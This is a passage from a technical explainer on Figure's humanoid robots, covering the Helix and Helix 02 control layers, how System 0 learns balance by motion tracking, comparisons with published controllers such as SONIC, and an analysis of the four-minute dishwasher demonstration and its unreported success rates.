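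Figure's video shows ten Figure 02 robots walking using the same network, without tuning for individual machines. This is good evidence that the policy didn't work only on a single, carefully adjusted robot. But Figure doesn't report how far the robots walked or how often they fell.

TIME's *The Robot in Your Kitchen* (2025) describes a reporter's August 2025 visit to Figure's headquarters, where two Figure 02 robots stood on soft flooring, connected to a gantry. The reporter shoved one of them, eventually with most of his weight, and it stayed up. Staff called the network that kept it balanced "system zero", the name Figure later gave to Helix 02's balance layer. Figure hasn't said whether this network was the March policy or a newer one.

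The walking policy had also learned to swing the arms in step with the legs, but Helix used the same arms to handle objects. A robot carrying a glass can't let both networks control its arms independently. Either one network must override the other, or a third program must combine their commands, and Figure never published how it resolved this. If Helix took over the arms while the robot walked, the walking policy also had to keep the robot balanced without the arm swing, which it may not have been trained to do.

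### Learning to navigate from human video

In September 2025, Figure connected Helix more closely to walking. *Project Go-Big* announced a large-scale effort to film people's everyday activities, with help from the property company Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes. It also reported, as a first result, that Helix, after training only on video filmed from people's own viewpoint, could follow instructions such as "Walk to the kitchen table" and steer a robot through a cluttered home.

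According to Figure, the navigation training used no robot demonstrations. One Helix network now produced both hand control and velocity commands. Figure calls the velocity commands SE(2) commands, after the mathematical name for position and heading on a flat surface. Each one specifies forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate.

The choice of output helps explain how video of people could train a robot. In video filmed from a person's viewpoint, the way the scene shifts between frames shows roughly how fast they are moving and turning. The three output numbers mean the same thing for a person and a robot, whatever the length of their legs. Figure doesn't explain exactly how it extracted them from the video. Joint targets would have been much harder to obtain, because such video doesn't show the angles of the person's knees, and a person's joints and proportions differ from the robot's.

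Figure didn't publish a success rate for this navigation or say how many homes or routes it tested. This navigation also doesn't show that the network coordinated walking with handling objects. A network with outputs for both can still use them one after the other, especially when it learned the two skills from separate sets of data.

### Why a velocity command is not leg control

Suppose Helix sends the command (0.3 m/s, 0, 0) as the robot approaches a table. Many leg movements would carry it out equally well, and the walking controller picks one without information about what the hands are about to do.

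The difference matters most once the robot arrives. Standing with its feet together, standing with one foot forward and crouching all fit the velocity command (0, 0, 0). Placing one foot 20 cm forward would extend the support polygon 20 cm to the front and let the robot lean farther for a long reach. Helix could not specify that stance through a velocity command. It also could not specify a raised foot, which the robot in Figure's 2026 kitchen video uses to lift the dishwasher door.

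Splitting the work also limits how much one network's errors can be used to improve another. If the robot misses a plate because it stopped with its feet badly placed, imitation training can adjust the reach or the velocity command, but not the walking policy, which was trained separately in simulation. And a walking policy that relies on proprioception can respond to a heavy pan only once the load starts to disturb the body, unless another layer signals it in advance.

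Other companies divide control in a similar way. In *KinetIQ*, a control system from the robot maker Humanoid, the lowest layer receives goals for the robot's pose and computes joint commands that account for balance and contact with the floor. These goals can specify more about posture than a velocity can, but the lowest layer still determines the final joint commands.

### Loading a dishwasher in 2025

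Loading a dishwasher is the best task for comparing the first Helix with its successor. Figure showed it in early September 2025, before announcing the navigation result. Figure's announcement, quoted in Dorn's *Humanoid Robot Autonomously Loads Dishes Into a Dishwasher Without Breaking Anything*, identifies the robot as "F.02", or Figure 02.

In *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, Figure says the robot learned to separate stacked plates and load them in order. It could also pick up a glass with one hand, turn it and place it with the other. The racks allowed only centimetres of error. Figure says it added these skills with new data alone, using the same model that had sorted packages and folded towels.

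The robot probably stood in place while it loaded the dishwasher. Figure doesn't mention it taking a step, and *Project Go-Big* lists dishwasher loading among the "upper-body manipulation tasks" that Helix had focused on before it learned to navigate. Another program or a person could have moved the feet, but the task as Figure describes it didn't require that. In the 2026 kitchen task, by contrast, the robot walks between the dishwasher and the cupboards.

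The robot also used its legs while standing in place. In *What I Learned Watching a Humanoid Robot Do Laundry*, Perrigo (2025) describes a robot squatting beside a washer-dryer, holding a basket in one hand and taking clothes from it with the other. Neither the upper-body outputs announced in February nor a velocity command would make a robot squat. Figure must have had some other way to set the legs' posture, perhaps a height command or a programmed pose, but it didn't describe one. On its first two tries, the robot dropped a piece of clothing and couldn't pick it up. It loaded the washer on the third. Perrigo doesn't say whether the legs, the hands or the camera view caused the trouble.

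Figure didn't report a success rate, the number of attempts or the number of broken dishes for the dishwasher task. Its results with towels show why a video can't substitute for those numbers. *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* reported fully autonomous folding with the same architecture. TIME reports that Figure posted a video of a Figure 02 folding five towels in a row a week before the magazine's August visit. During the visit, the towel caught on the edge of the basket more often than not, and the robot froze until an engineer reset it. If each attempt had less than an even chance of success, the robot would fold five in a row less than about 3% of the time. The set-up in the video may have been easier, or Figure may have filmed an unusually good run.

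The closest independent evidence on dishes is about the next robot, Figure 03. TIME's *Robots Doing Dishes* (2025) reports that the robot loaded a dishwasher during filming in late September, but that a person had to start the wash and help if it dropped something.

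## System 0: how Helix 02 keeps its balance while following commands

In Helix 02, System 1, the layer that turns sensing into movement, sends a target angle to every joint 200 times a second, including the hips, knees and ankles. These targets replace the walking speed that the legs used to receive. Joint angles alone can't keep the robot upright, because angles that balance it with empty hands may tip it over once it picks up a box or someone bumps into it. System 0, a separate network below System 1, follows the targets and corrects for such disturbances.

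Figure describes System 0 as a network with 10 million parameters. Its inputs are the state of all the joints and the motion of the robot's base, normally the pelvis or torso. It sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second, or five commands for each new target from System 1. Figure trained it entirely in simulation, on more than 1,000 hours of human movement, using more than 200,000 parallel environments.

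Figure also says that System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. Engineers therefore have less code to maintain, but the line count doesn't show which version balanced better, and Figure published no comparison. Some hand-tuned control modes remained for stairs and ramps.

### Learning to balance by copying people

Figure trained System 0 by motion tracking, which means rewarding a simulated robot for reproducing recorded human movement. Figure hasn't published the reward formula, but several research groups have described similar methods in full.

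The process starts with a recording of a person, usually from a motion-capture system that tracks points on the body. Software then converts the recording into movement that fits the robot, a step called motion retargeting. The software has to adjust the joint angles and the path of the pelvis together, because the robot and the person differ in size. If the person's legs are 90 cm long and the robot's are 80 cm, the same joint angles turn a 70 cm step into one of about 62 cm. If the software also copies the path of the person's pelvis, the robot's feet have to slide about 8 cm at every step.

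The simulated robot then has to follow the retargeted recording. At each moment the policy receives the pose to reproduce and outputs motor commands. The recording shows where each part of the body should be but not which motor torques will get it there, so the policy has to find those by trial and error.

A reward measures how closely the robot follows the recording. Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, use one of the simplest:

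r = exp(−Eₚ/σₚ²) + exp(−Eₒ/σₒ²) + exp(−Eᵥ/σᵥ²) + exp(−Eᵣ/σᵣ²)

Each E is a squared error averaged over selected parts of the body. The four terms cover position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation, and each works like the velocity reward shown earlier. Liao and colleagues subtract penalties for exceeding joint limits, for jerky commands and for collisions between the robot's own parts.

*SONIC* (Luo, Yuan et al., 2025) describes an NVIDIA controller that uses a similar reward with published settings. The reward's strictest term covers the head, wrists and ankles, with a σ of 10 cm. If all five are 5 cm from their targets, the term is 0.78 out of 1. It falls to 0.37 at 10 cm and 0.02 at 20 cm.

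A trial ends early if the robot falls or strays too far from the recording. *BeyondMimic* checks the height and tilt of one central body part and the heights of the hands and feet. *SuperMimic* (2026), which reuses most of *BeyondMimic*'s reward, ends a trial when the height of the robot's base is off by more than 25 cm or its tilt is too large. The policy earns no more reward after a trial ends, so falling lowers its total. *BeyondMimic* also starts new trials more often from the seconds of a recording where the robot has been failing.

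Domain randomisation then prepares the policy for a physical robot. SONIC's training varies floor friction, shifts the centre of mass of the robot's base by up to 7.5 cm forward or backward, and pushes the robot. It also distorts the targets by up to 5 cm in position. Distorting the targets matters because a tracking policy trains on recordings of people but later follows commands from another program. Liao and colleagues describe a "planning-control gap", in which a planner produces movements too unlike the training data for the controller to follow. Helix 02 faces the same risk, because System 0 has to follow whatever commands System 1 sends. Figure says it used "extensive domain randomization" but doesn't list what it varied.

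### Why one objective can cover many movements

Figure's 2025 walking controller relied partly on separate reward terms, such as one for matching a velocity. To teach a robot to crouch this way, engineers would have to add a term for the height of the pelvis, then adjust that term so that it didn't interfere with the others. With motion tracking, they add recordings of people crouching and leave the reward formula unchanged.

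Those recordings already contain the coordination of arms and legs, so nobody has to write a rule connecting them. People push their hips back as their shoulders go forward to reach a low shelf, and they shift their weight onto one foot before lifting the other. If 30 kg of a robot's upper body moves 10 cm forward, 20 kg of hips and thighs have to move 15 cm back to keep the centre of mass where it was. The tracking reward covers the hips as well as the hands, so a robot that reaches without moving its hips loses reward even before it starts to tip.

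The copied coordination is only approximately right because a robot's weight is distributed differently from a person's, so reinforcement learning has to find the remaining corrections. The recordings also have to include the relevant movements. Only 14,513 of SONIC's 317,189 training clips, fewer than 5%, are in its category for props and handling objects, although a separate category covers tool use. Figure gives no such breakdown for its own 1,000 hours of recordings. An actor who mimes lifting a heavy box doesn't need to lean back against its weight, so training on that recording would teach the robot the wrong posture.

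Luo and colleagues compared SONIC with OpenHomie, a controller built to walk at commanded velocities. In simulation, at commanded speeds of up to 5 m/s, SONIC stayed upright in 197 of 200 runs and OpenHomie in 86. Most of the difference came from speeds above about 2 m/s, where OpenHomie fell much more often. According to the paper's statistical notes, the two controllers' tracking errors cross over between low and high speeds, so OpenHomie was probably more accurate at the speeds a robot would use in a kitchen.

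OpenHomie also stopped benefiting from more computing power. It completed 95.0% of runs at up to 2 m/s when trained on 8 graphics processors (GPUs) and 91.2% when trained on 32, whereas SONIC kept improving up to 128. Luo and colleagues attribute this difference to how much guidance the data provides. Every frame of a new recording gives the policy another pose to learn from, but the policy learns little more from a velocity reward once the robot walks well.

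### Carrying 5 kg without a load sensor

Figure doesn't list weight or force measurements among System 0's inputs. The robot's fingertip sensors feed System 1 instead. Figure hasn't explained how System 0 compensates for a load, so the following mechanism is inferred from how similar controllers work.

Many of them drive each joint as if a spring connected it to a commanded angle:

torque = k × (commanded angle − actual angle) − damping

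A spring pulls only when stretched, so a load makes the arms droop below their target angle. The 5 kg box from the earlier examples, held 0.5 m in front of the shoulders, adds a torque of about 24.5 newton-metres, or 12 at each shoulder. With an illustrative k of 100 newton-metres per radian, the arms droop by about 7° and the box sinks 6 cm. This gap between the target and measured angles is called the tracking error. The robot also starts to pitch forward, which changes the motion of its base. A trained policy can respond to the tracking error and the base motion by commanding a higher arm angle and moving the hips back.

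In this arrangement, commanding an angle is a way of choosing a torque. Liao and colleagues deliberately use soft springs and write that their policy's commands aren't meant as positions to reach. Figure says only that System 0 outputs "joint-level actuator commands", which could mean angles or torques. It also doesn't define "joint state". If the joint state includes motor torque, the load would be easier to detect.

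Measurements on a physical robot support part of this account. *HAFO* (2025) reports tests of several controllers with a 1 kg weight in one hand and then in each hand. In one comparison system, which controlled the upper and lower body separately, the second weight nearly doubled the upper-body tracking error, from 0.28 to 0.53. It was too light to affect walking much, and the error in walking velocity rose only from 0.49 to 0.50.

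*HEFT* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a policy can carry a load without measuring it. During training, one network received the simulated load, along with other information that a physical robot wouldn't have, and compressed it into 256 numbers. A second network learned to estimate those numbers from the movement commands and the robot's recent motion. Only the second network runs on the physical robot, an L7 humanoid that is 175 cm tall and weighs 65 kg. The robot walked and squatted with 24 kg in its hands, more than a third of its own weight. In simulation, the policy completed 90% of the test movements with 25 kg and 75% with 30 kg, so 5 kg is a modest load by comparison.

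But this policy had been trained with loads. Liu and colleagues found that a weight the robot could manage while standing could destabilise it in a turn or a squat. So they split the recordings into five-second pieces and tested each with loads from 30 kg downward to find the most the robot could carry. They then kept training loads within those limits. Without the limits, the success rate fell to 80% at 25 kg and 62% at 30 kg.

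Figure doesn't say whether its simulated robots carried anything. Shifting the base's centre of mass, as in SONIC's training, only partly substitutes for carrying a load. If the base accounts for 20 of a robot's 60 kg, a 7.5 cm shift moves the whole robot's centre of mass by 2.5 cm, compared with 3.8 cm for the box. The shift also puts no extra weight on the arms.

Another way to handle a load is to change the target pose. *Intent-Aware Whole-Body Coordination for Human-Humanoid Collaborative Transport* (2026) trains its controller with reference postures calculated in advance for different loads. *ResMimic* (2025) starts with a general tracking policy that has no information about objects, then adds a second learned policy for handling them. In Helix 02, System 1 receives camera images and touch readings, so it could similarly command a backward lean before the robot lifts a box.

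### When the robot can't hold the requested pose

Suppose System 1 requests a long reach that would put the centre of mass 2 cm beyond the toes. The robot can't hold that pose, so it can keep its hips back and leave its hands short of the target, take a step, or fall.

Under SONIC's published reward, perfect tracking earns 7 points per time step. If the head and both wrists stay 5 cm short of their targets, the robot loses about 0.3 of those points. If it falls, it loses all its future reward, which training discounts by 1% per step, so it can lose up to 7/0.01 = 700 points. A policy trained this way should learn to give up some accuracy to stay upright.

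That depends on how the designers set the reward terms. *HuMI* (2026) describes a test in which the reward required equally precise hand tracking throughout a deep squat to pick something up. The robot either fell or struggled to settle in a barely stable pose from which it couldn't continue the task. The method's normal reward varies the required precision with the phase of the movement.

Figure says that System 0 ensures every motion is executed "smoothly, safely, and stably", but doesn't say what System 0 gives up when it can't both keep the robot balanced and reach the target pose. If it behaves like the published trackers, the hand will sometimes stop short of its target. System 1 would then have to detect the miss through the cameras or touch sensors and command a different pose or a step.

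For some commands or faults, there is no good compromise between following the command and keeping balance. SONIC's software stops the policy if any joint moves too fast, then sets all the joints to resist motion without holding a position. The robot yields gently instead of going limp, but nothing keeps it standing. *Ramping Figure 03 Production* mentions "fallback ladders", software that lets a robot reduce its performance or recover safely after a non-critical fault, but doesn't describe the individual steps.

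### What SONIC's measurements show

SONIC is the closest published counterpart to System 0. It runs on the Unitree G1, and NVIDIA has released SONIC's code and much of its data.

| | System 0 | SONIC, largest version |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 million | 42 million |
| Human movement in training | More than 1,000 hours | 611 hours |
| Parallel simulations | More than 200,000 | About 524,000 |
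| New commands per second | 1,000 | 50 |
| Success on unfamiliar movements, in simulation | Not published | 99.6% |
| Success on a physical robot | Not published | 123 of 124 movements |
| Average position error on a physical robot | Not published | 25.7 mm |

Figure's numbers are of the same order, so System 0 is plausible as described. SONIC's results indicate what motion tracking can achieve at this scale, but they don't measure System 0's performance.

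Luo and colleagues began with about 700 hours of motion capture. After retargeting, they removed movements that the robot couldn't perform, such as climbing stairs and sitting. They trained the largest version on 128 GPUs for seven days. In tests at different scales, performance improved with larger networks, more recordings and more GPUs. On types of movement absent from training, the 1.2-million-parameter network succeeded 98.0% of the time, with an average error of 27.7 mm. The 42-million-parameter network succeeded 99.6% of the time, which is a fifth as many failures, with an average error of 23.8 mm.

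Even with a 99.6% success rate, failures could be a problem in long tasks. The test contained 7,016 clips totaling 15 hours, so a 0.4% failure rate means about 28 failures, or one every half hour. Two of the failures Luo and colleagues illustrate are a zombie-like crawl and sitting down cross-legged, so everyday movements may fail less often. Still, a robot that works all day needs a much lower failure rate than one that performs for a few minutes.

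A run counted as successful if the heights of the base, hands and feet stayed within 25 cm of the recording, so the robot could drift across the floor and still pass. Liu and colleagues measured such drift in their own system. In simulation, with imperfect tracking of a human operator, the L7 ended about 56 cm from the intended place after walking roughly 5 m. Joint targets like those in Helix 02 don't specify a position in the room either, so System 1 has to use its cameras to correct any drift before the robot reaches for a plate.

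On the physical G1, Luo and colleagues tried each of the 124 movements once. The upper-body error was 22.2 mm, close to the 21.8 mm in simulation, but the error at the feet rose from 29.0 to 53.7 mm. Landing a foot 5 cm off target would use up a third of the 15 cm between the ankle and the toes in the earlier example. In a separate test, the robot kept its balance when they dropped an object of about 11 kg onto it from above head height.

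SONIC can also take commands from a vision-language-action model. With NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 issuing the commands, the robot succeeded in an average of 75% of attempts across five tasks. The hardest task was to pick up a soda can, walk to a bin, step on the pedal and throw the can in, and the robot succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. *SceneBot* (2026) classes SONIC as a tracker without object interaction. This is compatible with these results because the vision-language-action model can guide the hand even though SONIC has no information about the can.

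Success depended heavily on the form of the commands. In these tasks GR00T N1.5 mostly sent SONIC "motion tokens", short codes that the tracker had learned to turn into movement. When Luo and colleagues made it output explicit body poses instead, average success on three tasks fell from 68% to 27%, and no attempt with the soda can succeeded. They suggest that small errors in a detailed pose grow into large tracking failures. Figure's System 1 outputs explicit joint targets, which look more like the body poses than the tokens. But the comparison used poses of a human body model, so it doesn't show that joint targets for the robot would do as badly.

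Other groups have since adopted SONIC as a ready-made lower layer. Chen, Zhao and colleagues write in *Predicting Body-Part Engagement for Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) that researchers now commonly use it to record teleoperated examples and to run the models trained on them.

### Giving System 0 sight

The first release of System 0 had no camera input, as Figure acknowledged when it announced an upgrade later in 2026. The earlier version walked well on flat ground, but stairs, ramps and uneven ground "required hand-tuned mode switches and operator intervention".

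A controller without vision can respond to a step only after contact, or after an expected contact fails to happen. If a robot walked off an unseen step 18 cm high, its foot would take almost 0.2 seconds to cover the extra distance, even in free fall. In the pendulum example, the gap between the centre of mass and the feet doubled in about that time. On the way up, a foot raised only 5 cm hits the front of the step. To avoid both problems, the robot has to change its stride before it reaches the step.

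The upgraded System 0 uses images from the cameras in the robot's head. A stereo model uses the differences between the camera views to build a three-dimensional representation of the surroundings, which the policy receives along with the robot's proprioception. Figure trained the new version by reinforcement learning across thousands of randomised simulated terrains, then ran the same network on physical robots without further training. Figure says this works on real stairs and in varying light, but gives no success rates or step heights.

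Figure doesn't explain how the new camera input changes the division of work between System 0 and System 1. Leg targets suited to a flat floor would drive a foot into the front of a step. Either System 1 has to choose targets that fit the stairs, or System 0 has to depart from System 1's targets based on what the cameras show, in which case System 0 partly decides where the feet go.

In August 2026, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, posted a video of a Figure 03 climbing a short ladder and described the climb as fully autonomous. TechRepublic's *Figure 03 Humanoid Robot Climbs Ladder Autonomously in New Demo* (2026) reports that Figure credited Helix but published no success rates, test conditions or technical breakdown. Humanoid.guide's *Figure 03 demonstrates autonomous ladder climbing in video* adds that the company didn't disclose which control software the robot was running. The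 upgraded System 0 is the obvious candidate, but Figure's account of the upgrade mentions stairs, not ladders.

Balancing on a ladder is different because the hands can pull. If a 60 kg robot's centre of mass is 30 cm behind its feet and it grips a rung 1.2 m above them, its hands must pull with about 147 newtons to stop it from tipping backward. The arms become part of the robot's support, and moving a hand to the next rung affects balance as much as moving a foot.

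*LadderMan* (2026) trains a Unitree G1 to climb ladders. Starting from a single recorded climb, it uses motion tracking to train several specialist policies, then combines them into one policy that uses depth images. With this policy, the robot climbed real ladders without further training. A separate policy was trained for handling objects while on the ladder, and a person controlled that work remotely.

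## The dishwasher run: how Helix 02 combines walking and handling

System 0 can keep a robot upright while it follows joint targets, but it can't choose those targets. In the January 2026 version, it had no camera input, so it couldn't locate a bowl or a worktop. Systems 1 and 2 locate objects and choose the targets, and Figure extended both to cover the whole body.

### What changed in System 1

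| | First Helix, as announced | Helix 02 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera input | Onboard camera | Head cameras and a camera in each palm |
| Touch input | None | Sensors in every fingertip |
| Proprioception | Wrists and fingers | The whole body |
| Output | Wrist poses, finger movements, torso and head orientation | Targets for every joint, including the legs |
| Rate | 200 Hz | 200 Hz |

When a robot reaches into a dishwasher, its own hand and forearm often block the head cameras' view of the dish. The palm cameras, which Figure introduced with its Figure 03 robot, still provide a close view. Figure says the new cameras have twice the frame rate of the old ones, a quarter of the delay and a 60% wider field of view. The shorter delay helps most while the robot is walking. In the earlier example, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s misjudged positions by 5 cm because its images were a tenth of a second old.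 With a quarter of that delay, the error would be just over 1 cm. Figure describes the tolerance of a dishwasher rack as "centimeter-scale", so the difference could determine whether a plate goes into its slot.

Each fingertip sensor can detect as little as about three grams of force, or 0.03 newtons. For comparison, a robot holding a 300 g bowl by the rim, with a friction coefficient of 0.5, has to squeeze with about 2.9 newtons. If a footfall jolts the hand upward at 5 m/s², the average acceleration that Li and colleagues measured on a G1 stepping in place, the robot needs about 4.4 newtons to hold on. System 1 receives the fingertip forces and commands the step, so it could learn to tighten the grip just before a foot lands. Figure says the sensors help Helix recognise a slip before it occurs, but hasn't said whether the grip varies with the stride.

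The change in output matters most for combining walking and handling. System 1 now outputs the shoulder, elbow and leg angles that other programs used to calculate. The hand's position depends on every joint between the planted foot and the fingers, and the network has to learn this geometry in training. In return, it can bend the robot's knees to reach a low rack or put a foot forward before a long lean.

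Figure hasn't published the new System 1's size or how many hours of examples it learned from.

### What System 2 specifies

Figure illustrates the change in System 2 with example instructions. A typical one used to be "Pick up the ketchup". The new ones include "Walk to the dishwasher and open it" and "Carry the bowls to the counter", which each combine walking and handling. The second gives the objects and a destination, but doesn't specify which bowl the robot takes first, which hand it uses, where it stands or how many steps it takes. Figure says System 2 doesn't plan footsteps or coordinate the arms and legs.

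Another example, "Go back to the top rack and pick up the cups", suggests that the robot needs memory. During the kitchen task the rack is half full twice, once during unloading and once during loading. A single image of the rack may not show whether the next cup should come out or go in, so some part of the system has to track which stage the robot has reached. Figure says the robot "maintains task state across minutes of execution", but doesn't explain which part does this.

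Rivière and Denain (2026) report in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, that Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models to help the robots understand their progress through a task. Rivière and Denain don't say whether the robot used this connection in the kitchen.

This gap affects the comparison with state machines. If System 2 worked out the order of the chores from a general request, the sequence was learned. If an engineer wrote a list of instructions and the robot moved to the next one after finishing each, the top level was still a kind of state machine, although each stage could include both walking and handling. Figure credits System 2 with "sequencing behaviors", which fits the first possibility better but doesn't rule out the second.

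### Lifting a bowl while turning to leave

Suppose the illustrative 60 kg robot lifts a 300 g bowl from the rack while turning 30° towards the counter and beginning to step. The turn takes one second, during which System 1 issues 200 sets of joint targets and System 0 issues 1,000 commands, five for each set. If System 2 still runs at the first Helix's 7–9 Hz, it updates its latent vector about eight times in that second.

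System 2's vector represents something like "Carry the bowls to the counter". It changes little during the lift, because the goal stays the same.

System 1 handles the reach problem. A hand half a metre in front of the robot's spine would swing about 26 cm during a 30° turn if the arm stayed fixed relative to the torso. While the bowl is still between the prongs of the rack, the hand has to rise almost straight up, so the arm must swing back relative to the torso as fast as the torso turns. The turn moves the hand about 3.3 cm between System 2 updates, which is more than the rack allows, but only about 1.3 mm between sets of System 1 targets. System 0 runs fast enough to make the correction, but it has no information about where the bowl is.

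Balance involves both lower layers, System 1 and System 0. Holding the bowl 40 cm in front of the ankles moves the robot's centre of mass by only 2 mm. Extending the arms moves it more than 3 cm if they weigh 4 kg each and their centres move 25 cm forward. Stepping matters most, because with the feet 20 cm apart, the robot may have to shift its weight by up to 10 cm to stand on one of them. System 1 commands the hips, knees and ankles, so its targets should include this shift before the other foot lifts. Otherwise, System 0 would have to depart from the targets or let the robot tip.

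If the bowl catches on a prong, the arm falls behind its targets and the torso starts to pitch forward. System 0 can respond to both within about a millisecond. System 1, which receives the fingertip forces and the palm camera's view, can lower the bowl, tilt it and lift it again while System 0 keeps correcting the robot's balance.

| Part of the action | Layer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the bowls and the counter | System 2 | Figure's description |
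| Close the fingers on the rim | System 1 | Figure's description |
| Move the arm to offset the turn | System 1 | Inferred, because System 0 has no images |
| Shift weight before the foot lifts | System 1, with corrections from System 0 | Inferred from System 1's leg targets |
| Stay upright when the bowl catches | System 0 | Figure assigns balance and contact to it |
| Work the bowl free | System 1 | Inferred from its touch and camera inputs |

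The pendulum model from the first section shows why System 2 is too slow to balance the robot. For this robot, the gap between the centre of mass and the nearest point of support grows by up to 1.7% in the 5 milliseconds between System 1 targets. In the 125 milliseconds between System 2 updates, it can grow by half.

### The four-minute run

In Figure's video, a robot walks to a dishwasher, unloads it, carries the dishes across the kitchen, stacks them in cabinets, then reloads the machine and starts it. Figure counts 61 actions in four minutes and says that nobody reset the scene, helped the robot, or controlled it remotely.

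Rivière and Denain call this the most complete dishwasher demonstration by any robot. They note that the robot also added detergent but handled only glasses, bowls and plates, not forks or knives. They estimate that it worked about 40% slower than a person, who would therefore need roughly two and a half to three minutes. That is quick for a household robot, since most of the others in their review take several times as long as a person.

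Figure says the robot kept a stable grip on "delicate objects" through every step. Carrying an object while walking is easier than picking one up mid-stride, which Figure doesn't list among the things the run demonstrates. The robot may have stood still each time it reached into the rack, as a person unloading a dishwasher usually does.

With its hands occupied, the robot also closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot. These two actions test the coupling between balance and handling much harder than the dishes do. If the drawer resists with 30 newtons at a height of 80 cm, it moves the 60 kg robot's pressure point about 4 cm, 20 times as far as the bowl does. To lift the door, the robot has to balance on one foot while the other leg pushes. Swinging the centre of a 10 kg leg 25 cm forward also shifts the whole robot's centre of mass by about 4 cm, without counting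 the door's resistance.

The raised foot is also the clearest visible sign that the legs receive more than a velocity command. A programmed routine could raise the foot too, so the video supports Figure's account of System 1 but doesn't prove it.

In *New Helix Video Shows Robot Loading and Unloading Dishwasher Pretty Damn Well*, Tangermann sees the robot's use of its hip and foot as human-like flourishes that reveal the motion-capture data behind Helix 02. That data probably explains how the movements look, but not why the robot used its hip at that moment, because System 0 learned from the recordings only how to follow a movement, while System 1 chooses the movement. System 1 most likely learned to use the hip from examples in which a person closed a drawer that way. Figure hasn't said whether it did, or whether the robot would use its hip on a drawer it had never closed before.

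### Four tests of the hands

Figure released four shorter demonstrations with the kitchen video, in which a robot unscrews a bottle cap, takes one pill out of an organiser, pushes 5 ml from a syringe and picks metal parts out of a cluttered box. The pill is often hidden from the head cameras, so the robot depends on its palm camera and fingertips to find it. The metal parts, which come from Figure's own factory, overlap and can slide when the robot disturbs the pile.

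The syringe requires the most measurable precision. In a barrel with an inner diameter of 14.5 mm, 5 ml takes about 30 mm of plunger travel, so a 1 mm error changes the dose by about 3%. Figure writes "exactly 5 ml" in its heading but gives no measured volume.

These tasks show what the new sensors can do, but they show much less about walking. If the robot holds the bottle in one hand and turns the cap with the other, body sway moves both hands together and leaves the grip on the cap almost unchanged. Taking a pill from an organiser on a table is harder because the pill stays put while the body sways. But a robot that stands still faces only a small part of the problem that a walking robot faces.

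### What one successful run can show

Figure gave no success rate for the kitchen task. The Decoder also questioned how the robot would cope with a different kitchen layout and pointed out that the dishes were plastic. A plastic bowl survives being dropped or gripped too tightly, so mistakes that would break glassware and end the run might go unnoticed. Plastic is also light, but at these weights that makes balancing only slightly easier.

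Later reports have strengthened the doubt that Helix 02 could do the same in other kitchens. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, Helix 02 could do long tasks such as unloading a dishwasher only after Figure had collected data at the site where the robot would work. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, also reports that Helix 02 used data from the places where it would operate. The robot had therefore probably learned from examples recorded in the kitchen in the video. Tangermann wondered how it would fare in a messier kitchen than this "carefully set-up and controlled stage". Rivière and Denain found no demonstration of it in a new kitchen, and their general rule for such videos is that transfer "should not be assumed" unless it is explicitly shown.

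The missing success rate matters because small error rates add up over 61 actions, just as they did over the state machine's 100 handovers. If each action succeeds with probability p, and failures are again independent, the chance that all 61 succeed is

p⁶¹.

The robot's chance of completing the run is 54% if each action is 99% reliable, and 4% if each is 95% reliable. To complete nine runs out of ten, it would have to fail at no more than about one action in 580.

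We can't distinguish between these cases from a single video. If each action were 95% reliable, a team that recorded 16 attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one perfect run. At ten minutes per attempt, including the time to put the dishes back, filming would take less than three hours. There is no evidence that Figure worked this way, but we can't rule it out because Figure hasn't said how many attempts it made. Even a perfect first attempt would show little more than that each action was probably at least 95% reliable, since a less reliable robot would succeed less than one time in 20.

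Results from other robots suggest which values of p are realistic. Rivière and Denain report an average of about 52% for Physical Intelligence's robots on a set of difficult household challenges, and 95% when folding T-shirts and shorts. The battery maker CATL claims 99% for humanoids that plug in connectors. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in a day with 99.4% success. The comparison is loose because these rates cover different tasks, some much longer than one of Figure's 61 actions. Still, a household robot that gets each of 61 varied actions right 99% of the time would be very good by these standards.

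### How recovery changes the sum

As with the handovers, retries improve these odds. If the robot's fingers miss a cup, the cup is usually still in the rack. But the handover example assumed that the robot notices every failure and can retry it, which is unlikely in a kitchen. Let r be the share of failures that it does notice and can still put right. With one more try at each of those, the chance that an action eventually succeeds becomes

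p + (1 − p) × r × p.

The first term is the chance that the robot succeeds on its first attempt. The second is the chance that it fails in a way it can retry, then succeeds. With p at 95% and r at 80%, each action succeeds 98.8% of the time, and the chance of completing all 61 actions rises from 4% to 48%.

| Success at first try | Run completed, no retries | One retry, half of failures recoverable | One retry, 80% recoverable | One retry, all recoverable |
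|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4% | 20% | 48% | 86% |
| 99% | 54% | 73% | 88% | 99% |

Recovery can therefore matter as much as accuracy. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time and can retry every failure finishes more runs than one that succeeds 99% of the time and can't retry any. The first robot would also make about three visible mistakes in an average run.

Figure says the 61 actions included "implicit error recovery". Figure doesn't define the phrase, but it probably means that no separate routine handles failures. System 1 keeps choosing movements from current sensor data, so if a cup is still in the rack after a failed grasp, the same network can reach for it again.

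Earlier versions of Helix had some of this ability. Figure reported that Helix, when sorting packages, corrected its movement midway if a package shifted or a grasp landed badly, because the network took in new sensor readings more often. Figure also listed recovery from failed grasps and collisions among the skills the first Helix had learned for loading a dishwasher. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), a Chinese account of demonstration videos of the later Helix 2.5, describes a robot that misses the last object on a living-room floor, then approaches from a different angle and tries again.

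None of these accounts gives a value for r. Figure also doesn't say how many mistakes occurred in the kitchen run, or whether it counted a second try as a separate action.

The robot can't fix every failure by repeating the movement, for example if a glass breaks or a cup rolls under a cabinet. If it doesn't notice that a plate has slipped out of its slot, it will start the wash anyway. Falls are the worst case, and they result from the combination of walking and handling that Helix 02 was built to manage. Retries can make up for unreliable hands much more easily than for unreliable balance, because a missed cup takes only a few seconds to retry, while a fall ends the run and may break the robot.

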